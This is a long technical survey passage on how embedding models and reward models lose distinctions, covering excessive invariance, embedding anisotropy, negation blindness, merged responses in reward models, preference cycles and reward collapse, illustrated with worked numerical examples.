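CLIP-blind pairs are found among real photographs. Earlier, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) constructed images that differ in content but get identical class scores from a classifier. They call this failure excessive invariance. It is the opposite of the better-known adversarial example, in which a tiny change that a person would ignore alters the classifier's answer.

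Jacobsen and colleagues used an invertible network, which never gives two inputs the same output, so the input can be computed from the output. The first C coordinates of the output serve as the scores for C classes, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining coordinates of another, then ran the network backwards to get a new image.

For example, suppose the network maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₂) and only the first output counts as a score. The input (1, 2) gives (3, 2), and the input (0, 9) gives (9, 9). Combining the first output for (1, 2) with the second output for (0, 9) gives (3, 9), which comes from the input (−6, 9). This input has the same score as (1, 2) and the same second coordinate as (0, 9).

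On ImageNet, each new image looked like the one that had supplied its ignored coordinates, but all 1,000 of its class scores matched those of the other image. The network classified about as well as ResNet-18, a standard network, with an error rate of 29.5 per cent against 30.4. A gradient-based search also found images with approximately matching scores for ResNet-152, which is not invertible, so the problem is not limited to invertible networks.

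Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to cross-entropy. If z_s is the vector of class scores and z_n the ignored coordinates, the information about the label y divides into

I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n | z_s).

Training increases the first term but doesn't require the network to use a second clue when one is enough. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, the "cow" score can depend on the grass alone, and replacing the cow with a horse may not change the score. As a remedy, they train a second classifier to predict the label from z_n, and train the network to make that classifier fail. This moves information about the label into the scores. Their proof that the scores keep this information on altered images assumes that z_n carries no information about the label after training, and that the alteration does not add any.

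The experiment fixed only the class scores. In the invertible network, the content missing from those scores is still present in z_n. The constructed images may also lie outside the range of natural photographs, so they show what a classifier can miss but not how often this happens in use.

Training against ordinary adversarial examples can make excessive invariance worse, according to a follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Such training teaches a network to ignore every change below a certain size, but some small changes matter, such as a short extra stroke that turns a 1 into a 7.

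### Anisotropy in text embeddings

Many language models produce vectors that point in broadly similar directions, a property called anisotropy. In isotropic embeddings, the directions are spread evenly, and the cosine similarity between two random texts averages near zero. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that no layer of BERT, ELMo or GPT-2 produced isotropic word representations. Newer models vary greatly in anisotropy. Among six recent language models in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

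Much of the anisotropy comes from a shift that all the vectors share, like the large shared part in the encoders that Sun and colleagues tested. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), lowers it to −1. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that the token vectors of language models spread almost evenly around their mean, and that the Adam optimiser shifts that mean. If so, anisotropy is weak evidence of which meanings a model can distinguish.

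For embeddings of length 1 with mean μ, the average similarity between two random texts is ‖μ‖². Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, compared five models in detail and found values of ‖μ‖ from 0.19 to 0.85, which correspond to average similarities of 0.04 and 0.72. If the rest of each embedding is perpendicular to μ, removing the mean direction changes a similarity s to

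(s − ‖μ‖²)/(1 − ‖μ‖²).

At ‖μ‖² = 0.72, similarities of 0.80 and 0.90 become 0.29 and 0.64. The gap widens but the order stays the same, so a search that ranks texts by similarity returns the same results.

Removing the mean direction yields small gains in practice. Ren and colleagues tried it on 38 models, and classification results clearly improved for 29 and clearly worsened for none, but they had mostly chosen models with a large mean. In the five-model comparison, the average score changed by between −0.05 and +0.69 points. Whitening, which rescales every direction to equal variance, lowered the scores of all five models by 0.64 to 5.18 points.

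Contrastive training also reduces anisotropy, because it pushes the vectors of different texts apart. In *Scaling Language-Centric Omnimodal Representation Learning* (2025), training a multimodal model on pairs of texts alone also made its embeddings of images, audio and video more isotropic. But *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that the best degree of isotropy depends on the task, since classification and clustering benefit from tight groups. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), Llama models with supervised contrastive training did best overall on tests of word meaning even though their deeper layers were more anisotropic.

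Neither remedy guarantees that the embeddings preserve a particular difference in meaning. Centring subtracts the same vector from both embeddings, so the difference between them does not change. Contrastive training separates two meanings only if doing so lowers the loss on the training pairs.

### Why long texts converge

Many embedding models represent a text as one vector by pooling, usually averaging, the vectors of its tokens. Embeddings of long texts tend to be more alike than embeddings of short ones. Earlier research attributed this to attention, which smooths out differences between tokens more as a text gets longer. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the main cause is the mixing of different content.

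A simplified calculation shows how averaging produces convergence. Suppose sentence vectors have length 1 and an average similarity of s, and a text's vector is the average of m unrelated sentences. The dot product of two such averages is still about s, but their squared lengths shrink to about s + (1 − s)/m. Their cosine similarity is therefore roughly

s / (s + (1 − s)/m).

Gao and colleagues found an average similarity (s) of about 0.4 between sentences for bge-large, a widely used embedding model. For texts of ten sentences each, the formula gives a similarity of 0.87. If centring reduces s to zero, the formula gives zero for texts of any length, so centring removes this part of the effect.

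It does not recover the meaning of the individual sentences. Gao and colleagues prove that if C is the average cosine distance (one minus the similarity) between the k sentences of a text, the average distance from the text's vector to its sentences is

1 − √(1 − C(k − 1)/k).

For ten sentences, the distance between the text and each sentence is 0.05 when C is 0.1 and 0.32 when C is 0.6. A text on many subjects is therefore farther from each of its sentences than a text on one subject. Real models process the whole text together instead of averaging sentence vectors, but in a test with bge-large the two distances still rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

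To separate the effect of length from that of content, Gao and colleagues built longer texts by repeating one sentence, joining neighbouring sentences or joining random ones. On scientific abstracts, going from one sentence to ten random ones reduced the average distance between embeddings about three times as much as repeating the same sentence ten times. Length alone had some effect, but mixed content had a larger one. These texts were at most ten sentences long, so the relative effects could differ for whole documents.

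They also tested search by using single sentences as queries and checking whether the nearest text was still the one built from the original nearest sentence. It almost always was with repeated sentences, but only about 70 per cent of the time with two neighbouring or random sentences, and less often with more sentences. This comparison exaggerates the damage because, when neighbouring sentences are joined in pairs, most sentences appear in two texts, and the measure counts only one of them as correct even though both contain the query.

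Anisotropy did not predict search quality in their comparison. The average distance between sentences was about 0.2 in e5-large, 0.6 in bge-large and 0.8 in all-mpnet, yet the three models perform similarly on practical tasks. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) also says that the link between isotropy and performance is complex and has not been shown to be causal.

### Negation

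"The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share a topic and nearly all their words, but they contradict each other. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) used a tool to negate sentences from a collection of pairs that people had rated for similarity, then tested whether embeddings placed each sentence closer to its negation or to its partner in the collection. When people had rated the partner nearly equivalent, the negation was still at least as close in 23 per cent of cases. For partners rated roughly similar, the negation was closer about half the time.

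In a harder test, a model must pick the true paraphrase from three sentences that combine negation with antonyms, as in "not cold" and "hot". Cao also used a small set of examples to identify the coordinates that separate negations from paraphrases, and tried giving them more weight. The table shows average accuracy on this test, where guessing gives 33.3 per cent.

| Embedding models | Original (%) | Reweighted, 200 examples (%) |
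|---|---|---|
| Two older sentence encoders | 33.8 | 45.1 |
| Eight general-purpose encoders | 59.2 | 73.7 |
| Three built on large language models | 65.1 | 77.0 |

The average for the last group combines widely varying scores. One model with 7 billion parameters scored 81.8 per cent before reweighting, while the other two scored 55.0 and 58.5, below the average of the smaller general-purpose encoders.

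Reweighting cannot add information, so its success shows that the embeddings already encoded some of the difference in meaning. Suppose a sentence has the embedding (1, 0, 0.2), where the last coordinate records negation. A paraphrase has (1, 0.5, 0.2), and the negated sentence has (1, 0, −0.2). The negated sentence is closer to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 compared with 0.90 for the paraphrase. Doubling the last coordinate in all three embeddings makes the paraphrase closer, at 0.91 compared with 0.72 for the negated sentence.

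*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about models that match text with images. Adding "not" to a phrase moved its embedding by 31 per cent of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. The embeddings therefore captured the negation, but cosine similarity did not use it to rule out images of the negated object. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), negated queries to two audio-language models also favoured recordings that contained the unwanted sound. In one of the models, changing which sound a query negated had little effect on its embedding, and the versions had a similarity of 0.90.

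Contrastive training can teach this distinction if it uses negated sentences as negatives. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes a sentence encoder on sentence triples built for this purpose. Cao warns that this may harm tasks that depend on topic. Someone searching for articles about white horses may want both sentences about the horse, so placing them together is harmful only when the difference in meaning matters.

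A more capable language model does not by itself produce better embeddings. In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built embedding models from four language models, each taken before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. After the same contrastive training, the two versions of each model differed by less than 0.7 points in average score on all three benchmarks. These benchmarks measure general embedding quality, so the embeddings could still have become better at handling negation.

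### Scores based on embedding similarity

Developers often use embedding similarity to evaluate a model's output. CLIPScore rates how well a caption fits an image by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings, multiplied by 2.5, with negative values set to zero. If two images have the same embedding, every caption gets the same score for both. For embeddings a and b of length 1 and a caption embedding t, the two similarities differ by

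a·t − b·t = (a − b)·t.

The difference is small if a and b are close, or if the caption's embedding is nearly perpendicular to a − b. A CLIP-blind pair with a similarity of 0.95 has ‖a − b‖ = 0.32, which is large enough for a suitable caption to separate the images. But in Tong and colleagues' matching test, the CLIP model matched both images to the right descriptions in only 19.3 per cent of pairs. CLIPScore uses the same similarities, so with that encoder it would misjudge at least one match in about four pairs out of five.

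BERTScore compares a text with a reference by matching each token to the most similar token in the other text, using contextual embeddings, and averaging the similarities in each direction. Suppose the reference is "The horse is white" and the output is "The horse is not white". If the four shared words each match at 0.95 and the best match for "not" is 0.60, the similarities average 0.95 over the reference's tokens and 0.88 over the output's. The final score is their harmonic mean, 0.91. Adding "very" instead of "not" could lower the score just as much, although it barely changes the meaning.

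Cao notes that developers also use embedding similarity to judge whether a language model's answers are correct. If the reference answer is that a medicine is safe for children, an answer that it is not safe may score higher than a correct answer that is worded differently. Averaging over more answers does not fix this, because the error comes from the encoder and recurs in every similar case. A reward computed from image embeddings has the same weakness. Developers can check for it with minimal pairs, such as a correct answer and its negation, before they rely on the score.

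## What merged responses cost a reward model

Because r = g(φ(x,y)), a reward model gives two responses with the same representation the same reward, so it predicts an even split between them. If people prefer one of them 90 per cent of the time, the model's average Bradley-Terry loss on that comparison is ln 2, or 0.693. A model that predicted 90 per cent would have an average loss of 0.325. Merging the responses therefore adds 0.368 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural) to the loss, and no score head can reduce this excess.

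For a true probability p and a predicted probability q, the excess loss is the KL divergence

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With q = 1/2, it is 0.020 when 60 per cent of people prefer one response and 0.637 when 99 per cent do.

Merging two responses also makes the reward model less accurate when it compares either of them with a third. Suppose people prefer A to B and A to C 90 per cent of the time, and have no preference between B and C. Rewards of 2.2, 0 and 0 match these preferences. If the encoder merges A and B, and each is compared with C equally often, the model does best by predicting that each beats C 70 per cent of the time, which requires a reward gap of 0.85. It then underrates A relative to C and ranks B above C, although people have no preference between B and C. The excess loss is 0.116 for comparisons of A with C and 0.087 for comparisons of B with C.

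Developers can easily miss the effect of merged responses. If one comparison in a thousand is between merged responses and people agree on it 90 per cent of the time, merging them adds only 0.0004 nats to the average loss.

### Embedding loss and agreement cost

A reward model can also fit badly because people's preferences are inconsistent with any single score. Dong and colleagues separate this problem from merging. Let p̄ be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to y′ for a given prompt. Let p̃ be the average of p̄ over all pairs of responses that have the same two representations as y and y′. If L* is the loss of a model that knows p̄ for every pair, and Δr = r(x,y) − r(x,y′), then

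L(r) − L* = E[D(p̄‖p̃)] + E[D(p̃‖σ(Δr))].

The first term, the embedding loss, is the information lost when the encoder replaces the preference on each pair with an average over merged pairs. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far those averages are from the closest preferences that score differences can produce. The split is exact because Δr is the same for all pairs the encoder merges, so the terms involving the reward depend on p̄ only through its average over those pairs.

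An encoder that separates every response has no embedding loss. A constant encoder gives every response the same score. It has no agreement cost because each pair occurs in both orders, so the average preference is 1/2, which equal scores fit perfectly.

Agreement cost arises because scores force preferences to add up. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that y₁ beats y₂ are r₁ − r₂, so the log-odds around any triangle of responses must sum to zero:

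(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0.

If 70 per cent of people prefer y₁ to y₂ and 70 per cent prefer y₂ to y₃, the scores imply that 84 per cent prefer y₁ to y₃. If the actual figure is also 70 per cent, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though everyone would agree on the majority ranking. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting cost:

agreement cost ≥ (1/18) E[κC²].

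Here C is the sum of the log-odds of p̃ around a random triangle, and κ is the smallest value of p̃(1 − p̃) among its three pairs. The bound assumes the reward model's predictions are no more extreme than p̃.

### A cycle of three responses

Dong and colleagues' three-response example is a preference cycle. The responses have the yes-or-no features y₁ = (1,0), y₂ = (0,1) and y₃ = (1,1). Two-thirds of annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, two-thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two-thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. Three annotators with the rankings y₁ > y₂ > y₃, y₂ > y₃ > y₁ and y₃ > y₁ > y₂ would produce these majorities, although each annotator is consistent. Social choice theorists call this Condorcet's paradox. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 3 ln 2, or 2.08, instead of zero.

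A coarse encoder that keeps only the first feature merges y₁ and y₃. One of these beats y₂ two-thirds of the time and the other a third of the time, so the average is 1/2, and p̃ is 1/2 for every pair. Drawing two responses at random gives nine ordered pairs. The three that match a response with itself add no loss, and the other six each add D(2/3‖1/2), or 0.0566 nats. The average over all nine is 0.038 nats, all of it embedding loss, because equal scores fit p̃ exactly and leave no agreement cost.

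A fine encoder that keeps both features separates all three responses and has no embedding loss. But the cycle is symmetric across the three responses, so the best scores are still equal and the model still predicts 1/2 everywhere. The model's agreement cost is 0.038 nats. The lower bound here is 0.012, which is valid but loose. The total is the same as before.

A finer encoder does help when preferences are consistent. In the earlier example with A, B and C, separating A from B lowers the average excess loss over the nine pairs from 0.127 nats to zero.

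*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least three annotators and under certain assumptions about how their rankings vary, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But a few cycles among a thousand responses would barely change the average loss, because those responses form about 166 million triangles.

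### Experiments with embedding size

Dong and colleagues argue that reward models can do best with embeddings of intermediate size. They prove that as an embedding gains coordinates, a lower bound on its embedding loss never rises and a lower bound on its agreement cost never falls. The result requires the embeddings to be nested, meaning that the smaller one merges every pair of responses that the larger one merges. Adding coordinates without changing the existing ones satisfies this condition.

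They tested the prediction on four sets of preferences:

- synthetic items, with several types of annotator whose tastes included a cyclic component;
- Jester, in which people rated jokes;
- Sushi, in which people ranked types of sushi;
- MT-Bench, in which people compared chatbot answers in conversations of several turns.

For the real data they used pretrained sentence encoders and fitted one freely adjustable score to each group of merged items. They also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy's probabilities imply a reward for each response. In all these tests, as they added coordinates, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of coordinates.

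The encoder alone cannot explain that minimum. When embeddings are nested, a head on the larger one can reproduce any scores available on the smaller one by giving equal scores to the responses that only the larger one separates. The lowest achievable total therefore cannot rise with embedding size, and the agreement cost of the best scores can rise by no more than the embedding loss falls. If the total does rise, the scores were not the best available for the larger embedding.

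In the DPO tests this could happen easily, because the researchers kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group. Suppose a policy implies rewards of 1 and −1 for two responses that people like equally. An embedding that merges them gives both the average reward of 0, which is correct. If the embedding separates them instead, the policy's error remains, and the excess loss on the pair rises from zero to 0.43. For the explicit rewards, possible causes include gradient descent stopping before it reached the best fit, or the fit weighting the groups differently from the final loss.

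Limited data would be a better reason to prefer a smaller embedding, since finer groups leave fewer comparisons for estimating each score. The experiments do not test this, because the researchers calculated the losses on the full datasets instead of held-out comparisons. The sentence encoders were also much smaller than the language models behind most reward models. Two separately trained language models are not nested, so the larger one may merge a pair of responses that the smaller one keeps apart.

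### Retraining as the responses change

Developers often retrain a reward model on new responses from the policy it helped train. Dong and colleagues model this as a series of rounds. Each round fits a reward r to the current responses, then makes high-scoring responses more common by multiplying the frequency of each response by a factor proportional to e^{βr}, where β > 0 sets the strength of the change.

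For a given embedding, the average of (p̄ − p̃)² then changes by exactly the covariance between this squared error and the factor by which each pair becomes more common. If the embedding does worst on the responses that score highest, its average error grows. Fitting the reward does not prevent this. In a synthetic test that started from a constant embedding and ran for ten rounds, the total excess loss and the embedding loss both increased, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the embedding's size.

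The process settles only when all responses that still occur have the same reward, since otherwise their frequencies keep changing. Dong and colleagues count this as a failure because such a reward no longer ranks anything. But a process that had discarded everything except the best responses would also end with equal rewards. Their result shows that retraining does not guarantee a good balance between the two losses. It does not cover ordinary fine-tuning of an encoder and head on a fixed set of comparisons.

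### Disagreement that merging hides

The coarse encoder in the cycle example has zero agreement cost, yet two-thirds of annotators prefer y₃ to y₁. A constant encoder has zero agreement cost on any dataset, even though it is useless. Developers should therefore compare encoders by total excess loss, not by agreement cost alone.

Merging can help when the differences it removes are noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations come from people who have no underlying preference about the responses they compare. Suppose two responses differ only in a synonym, and annotators have compared each with a third response 20 times. Merging the two gives 40 comparisons for one estimate and reduces its standard error by about 30 per cent.

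Other disagreement reflects real differences between people. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that annotators in two datasets of human ratings and comparisons often split into clusters or opposing camps instead of varying slightly around a shared opinion. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that when several interpretations are valid, the method of pooling annotations determines which ones the reward model can learn. Merging responses has a similar effect. If one group of users wants medical answers to include a warning and another doesn't, an encoder that ignores the warning removes the conflict from the data, and neither group gets what it asked for.

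A single score can hide disagreement even when the encoder separates the responses. If half the annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the best-fitting reward gap is zero, just as it would be if everyone were indifferent. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore gives each response a mean reward and a variance. These can represent uncertainty but not a preference cycle, because under the paper's Gaussian model the response with the higher mean is always preferred more than half the time.

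General preference models can represent cyclic preferences because they take both responses as input and predict the probability that one beats the other, without computing a score for each. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) shows that this flexibility can require more annotations. With ten responses and 20 annotations per pair, a scalar model can estimate each response's score from the 180 annotations involving that response, while an unrestricted preference model has only 20 annotations from which to estimate each pair's probability.

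Neither approach recovers a difference that the encoder has removed. A general preference model that receives the same vector for both responses must predict 1/2, because its predictions for the two orders sum to 1. These models can reduce how much agreement is lost, but they still need an encoder that separates the responses.

### Reward models on fixed embeddings

If developers freeze the encoder and train only the head, the embedding loss on a given set of responses is fixed before training starts, but training takes little compute. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks and decision trees on 2,048-coordinate embeddings from Gemma 2B, a small Google language model. On 10,000 examples, a three-layer network took 28 seconds to train on a CPU. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B itself as a reward model took 79 minutes on a GPU.

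They compared these models on prompts from Anthropic's datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness, using 500 to 10,000 comparisons with error rates of about 5 to 45 per cent. The models trained on fixed embeddings always beat a fine-tuned GPT-2. They matched the fine-tuned Gemma 2B on harmlessness, and matched or beat it when comparisons were few or very noisy. On helpfulness, they fell behind, and Gemma 2B gained more from additional and cleaner comparisons.

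The annotator in these tests was another reward model that gave each response a single score, so its preferences contained no cycles apart from those caused by random errors. Inconsistent preferences therefore cannot explain the gap on helpfulness. The fixed embeddings may have lacked some distinctions that matter for helpfulness, or they may have held them in a form that the small heads could not learn to use. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

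Results on human comparisons are mixed. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a linear reward model predicted 66 per cent of Anthropic's comparisons correctly, against 62 per cent for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. In *OR Else* (2026), a head with about a million parameters, trained on a frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama model, reached only 60 to 61 per cent, even on the comparisons used for training. Merged representations could explain this low accuracy, but so could inconsistent annotations or too little training (three passes over 8,000 pairs).

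Benchmark accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a reward model can make particular distinctions. If 2 per cent of the test pairs have merged representations and each tie counts as half correct, merging lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. A policy may produce such pairs much more often than they appear in the benchmark. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that a linear head on frozen vision-language features can make a strong reward model, but that higher preference accuracy need not improve best-of-N selection, where a developer generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Retraining on verified outputs from the policy improved image caption selection but lowered benchmark accuracy.

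### Rewards computed from token probabilities

DPO's implicit reward does not use a score head. It compares the probability that the trained model π gives a response with the probability under a reference model π_ref, usually the same model before training:

explicit: r = u·φ(x,y),  implicit: r = β ln [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

Here u is the weight vector of a linear head and β is a positive constant. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. They found that implicit rewards depend more on the exact wording of a response.

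Their explanation starts from a single training step on a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. With the encoder fixed, the explicit reward of another response y to the same prompt changes in proportion to

φ(x,y)·(φ(x,y⁺) − φ(x,y⁻)).

If the encoder places a paraphrase y of y⁺ close to it, raising the reward of y⁺ usually raises the reward of y too, whatever its wording. For implicit rewards, the change in y's reward also depends on which tokens the two responses share.

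Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes", "No", "Sure" or "Nope", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Training on a comparison in which people preferred "Yes" to "No" raises the model's internal score for "Yes" and lowers the one for "No". If each score changes by 1, the probabilities become 0.73, 0.07, 0.13 and 0.07. "Sure" and "Nope" have each lost a third of their probability, so their implicit rewards have fallen by the same amount, and the model has learned nothing about which of them is better. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and a fixed encoder, an implicit model's accuracy on tokens absent from the training data stays at 50 per cent, while an explicit model can rank them correctly if the representations have a suitable structure.

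They then tested longer responses and trained all the parameters. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the chosen responses expressed agreement. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones ranked the agreeing response higher only about 2 per cent of the time.

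On larger datasets the gap was smaller, and sometimes it reversed. The table shows average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
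| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Razin and colleagues do not explain why implicit models trained on chat did better on maths and code. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences. An implicit model scored 55.4 on this test and several explicit ones scored between 61.9 and 70.0, but these models had different training data.

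Razin and colleagues tested another proposed explanation for the weakness of implicit models, that they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The task used routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are much easier to check than to find. The implicit models judged 99.3 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit ones, but could not produce a single correct route. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on a ratio of probabilities. Raising the probability of a correct route from one in a trillion to one in a billion increases its reward by 6.9β, but the model will still almost never generate it.

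Explicit models handle paraphrases well because the encoder places responses with similar meanings close together. This closeness is harmful when the responses differ in a way that matters, as a statement and its negation do. An implicit reward adds up a term for every token, including one for "not", so it can differ between the two even if their final vectors are identical. Razin and colleagues tested changes of wording, language and subject but not such pairs, so it is unclear whether implicit models handle them better in practice.

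## How reward-model training flattens scores and features

Reward-model training can remove distinctions that the encoder had at the start. Sometimes only the scores flatten, and every prompt gets the same spread of rewards although the representations remain different. In other cases the representations become more similar, and the scores flatten as a result.

### Why a ranking objective gives every prompt the same scores

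Annotators sometimes rank several responses to a prompt instead of comparing two. Song, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, analysed reward models trained on such rankings. For a prompt with n responses, numbered from best to worst, training maximises

Σ_{i<j} U(rᵢ − rⱼ),  0 ≤ rᵢ ≤ 1,

where the utility U is an increasing function. With U(t) = ln σ(t), this is the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed.

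This expression does not depend on the content of the prompt or the responses. If the network is flexible enough to maximise it for every prompt at once, the result is reward collapse, in which the best response to every prompt gets the same score, the second-best responses all get the same score, and so on. Song and colleagues argue that the distribution of scores should depend on the prompt, with answers to "what is the capital of New Zealand" scoring either high or low and short stories about a best friend covering a continuous range.

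U determines the shape that all prompts share. The table shows the best scores for four responses and the distribution that the scores approach as the number of responses grows.

| Utility U(t) | Scores for four responses | Many responses |
|---|---|---|
| t | 1, 1, 0, 0 | half at 0, half at 1 |
| ln σ(t) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | at least 35% at each end |
| ln t | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 | densest near 0 and 1 |
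| −1/t | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | uniform |

With the Bradley-Terry utility, the two best responses get the same score even though annotators ranked one above the other. Raising the second response's score towards 1 narrows its gap to the best response but widens its gaps to the two worst ones. The slope of the utility, ln σ(t), falls from 0.50 at a gap of t = 0 to 0.27 at t = 1. Each unit of increase in the second score therefore lowers the utility by at most 0.50 through the narrower gap and raises it by at least 0.54 through the two wider gaps, so the second score rises until it reaches 1.

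These ties depend on scores being limited to between 0 and 1, and most reward models have no such limit. Without one, doubling all the scores always improves the Bradley-Terry objective on a consistent ranking, so the objective has no maximum. The spread of the scores then depends on when training stops and on any penalty on large weights or scores.

### An experiment with word counts

Song and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data in which the better response was the longer one. They took questions with long answers and cut each answer to eight different lengths. For "open-ended" questions, which stood in for prompts such as story writing, the lengths ranged almost uniformly from 10 to 80 words. For "concrete" questions, most lengths were close to either 30 or 60 words. They assigned each question to a type at random and added a phrase identifying the type to the prompt.

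They then trained DeBERTa V3, a pretrained text encoder, on 8,192 questions for about one pass through the data. A sigmoid function kept the scores between 0 and 1. With a single utility for all prompts, the score distributions for the two types of prompt converged on the training questions and on 16 test questions. The utility U(t) = t pushed the scores to the two ends of this range, and −1/t spread them evenly. With ln σ(4t), the two highest scores were at 1 and the two lowest at 0.

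This is good evidence that the mechanism works as predicted when the rankings are consistent and easy to learn. It is weaker evidence for human rankings, which contain errors and contradictions that a network cannot fit in a single pass.

Reward collapse can occur without any representations merging. Two responses that both score 1 can have very different vectors, and a new head on the same encoder could separate them. Reward collapse can also occur when the effective rank is high.

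### A different utility for each prompt

Stopping training early avoids reward collapse, but Song and colleagues consider this arbitrary, because it is hard to know when to stop and the model may not yet have learned other important features. They propose choosing the utility function according to the prompt. Their experiment used −1/t for open-ended questions and t for concrete ones. The reward distributions for the two types of question then separated during training, on the test questions as well.

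The remedy requires someone to decide how open-ended each prompt is. It also prescribes the distribution of scores instead of learning it from people. If every answer to one story prompt is excellent and the answers to another vary widely in quality, both prompts still get evenly spread scores, because a ranking records only the order of the answers.

### Whether pairwise training has the same effect

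In ordinary pairwise data, annotators can disagree, and their disagreement carries information about the size of a difference. Song and colleagues extend their analysis to this case by weighting each utility by the probability that people prefer response i to response j:

Σ_{i,j} U(rᵢ − rⱼ) σ(θᵢ − θⱼ),

where θᵢ is the true quality of response i under the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that, for a suitably curved U, responses of similar quality get similar scores. The scores therefore depend on quality as well as rank, and prompts with different qualities can have different distributions. The utility still influences the shape, with t pushing the scores apart and −1/t evening them out. The support for this extension is a proof and numerical solutions for 20 responses; Song and colleagues did not train a model on pairwise data.

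With the Bradley-Terry utility and no limit on the scores, the maximum is at rᵢ = θᵢ, up to an additive constant. A pair on which 60 per cent of people agree gets a score gap of 0.41, and one with 99 per cent agreement gets a gap of 4.60. Reward collapse therefore does not occur if the data reflect these percentages and training reaches the maximum.

However, many datasets have only one label for each pair. If a network fits every label exactly, training doesn't push it to give narrow preferences a smaller score gap than strong ones. If scores are limited to the range 0 to 1 and each prompt has two responses, one response ends up with a score of 1 and the other with 0. Pairwise training can therefore produce the same effect, but only if the network fits individual labels instead of learning how often people agree on similar pairs.

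### When representations and scores shrink together

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a case in which the representations flatten too. In a reward model based on Llama, fine-tuning on a narrow set of preferences reduced the angle between the representations of sound and harmful responses from 27.6 to 3.5 degrees at the last token, which is the one scored. This happened whether the new data favoured harmful answers or merely polite ones. With the vectors averaged over all positions, the angle in the final layer shrank by at most 8.5 degrees.

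The average reward margin on held-out comparisons fell from 37.06 to between 2.63 and 3.56. The smaller angle between the two responses' representations can account for much of this drop. With a linear head u, the margin is u·(φ_w − φ_l), where φ_w and φ_l represent the preferred and the other response. If their lengths stay the same, these vectors are almost eight times as far apart at 27.6 degrees as at 3.5 degrees.

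Smaller margins alone do not make a ranking worse, since dividing every score by ten leaves the order unchanged. But if the noise in the scores shrinks less than the margins do, it will reverse the order more often.

### Why close pairs learn slowly

Once two representations are close, the Bradley-Terry loss does little to separate their scores. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show this by working out the gradient for a single comparison. With a linear head, the reward gap is d = u·(φ_w − φ_l) and the loss is −ln σ(d). Differentiating with respect to u gives

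∂L/∂u = −(1 − σ(d)) (φ_w − φ_l).

The length of this gradient is

(1 − σ(d)) ‖φ_w − φ_l‖.

The first factor is the prediction error, which is near 1 when the model badly misranks a pair and near 0 when it ranks the pair correctly with confidence. The second is the distance between the pair's representations, which does not depend on whether the model ranks the pair correctly.

Suppose a model gives tied scores to the responses in each of two pairs, so the prediction error is 0.5 for both. If the representations are 10 apart in one pair and 0.1 apart in the other, the gradients have lengths of 5 and 0.05. The difference in learning speed is even greater. A gradient step of size η changes the pair's own reward gap by

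Δd = η (1 − σ(d)) ‖φ_w − φ_l‖²,

because the distance enters once through the change in u and again when the head applies the new u to the pair. With η = 0.01, the gap grows by 0.5 for the distant pair and by 0.00005 for the close one.

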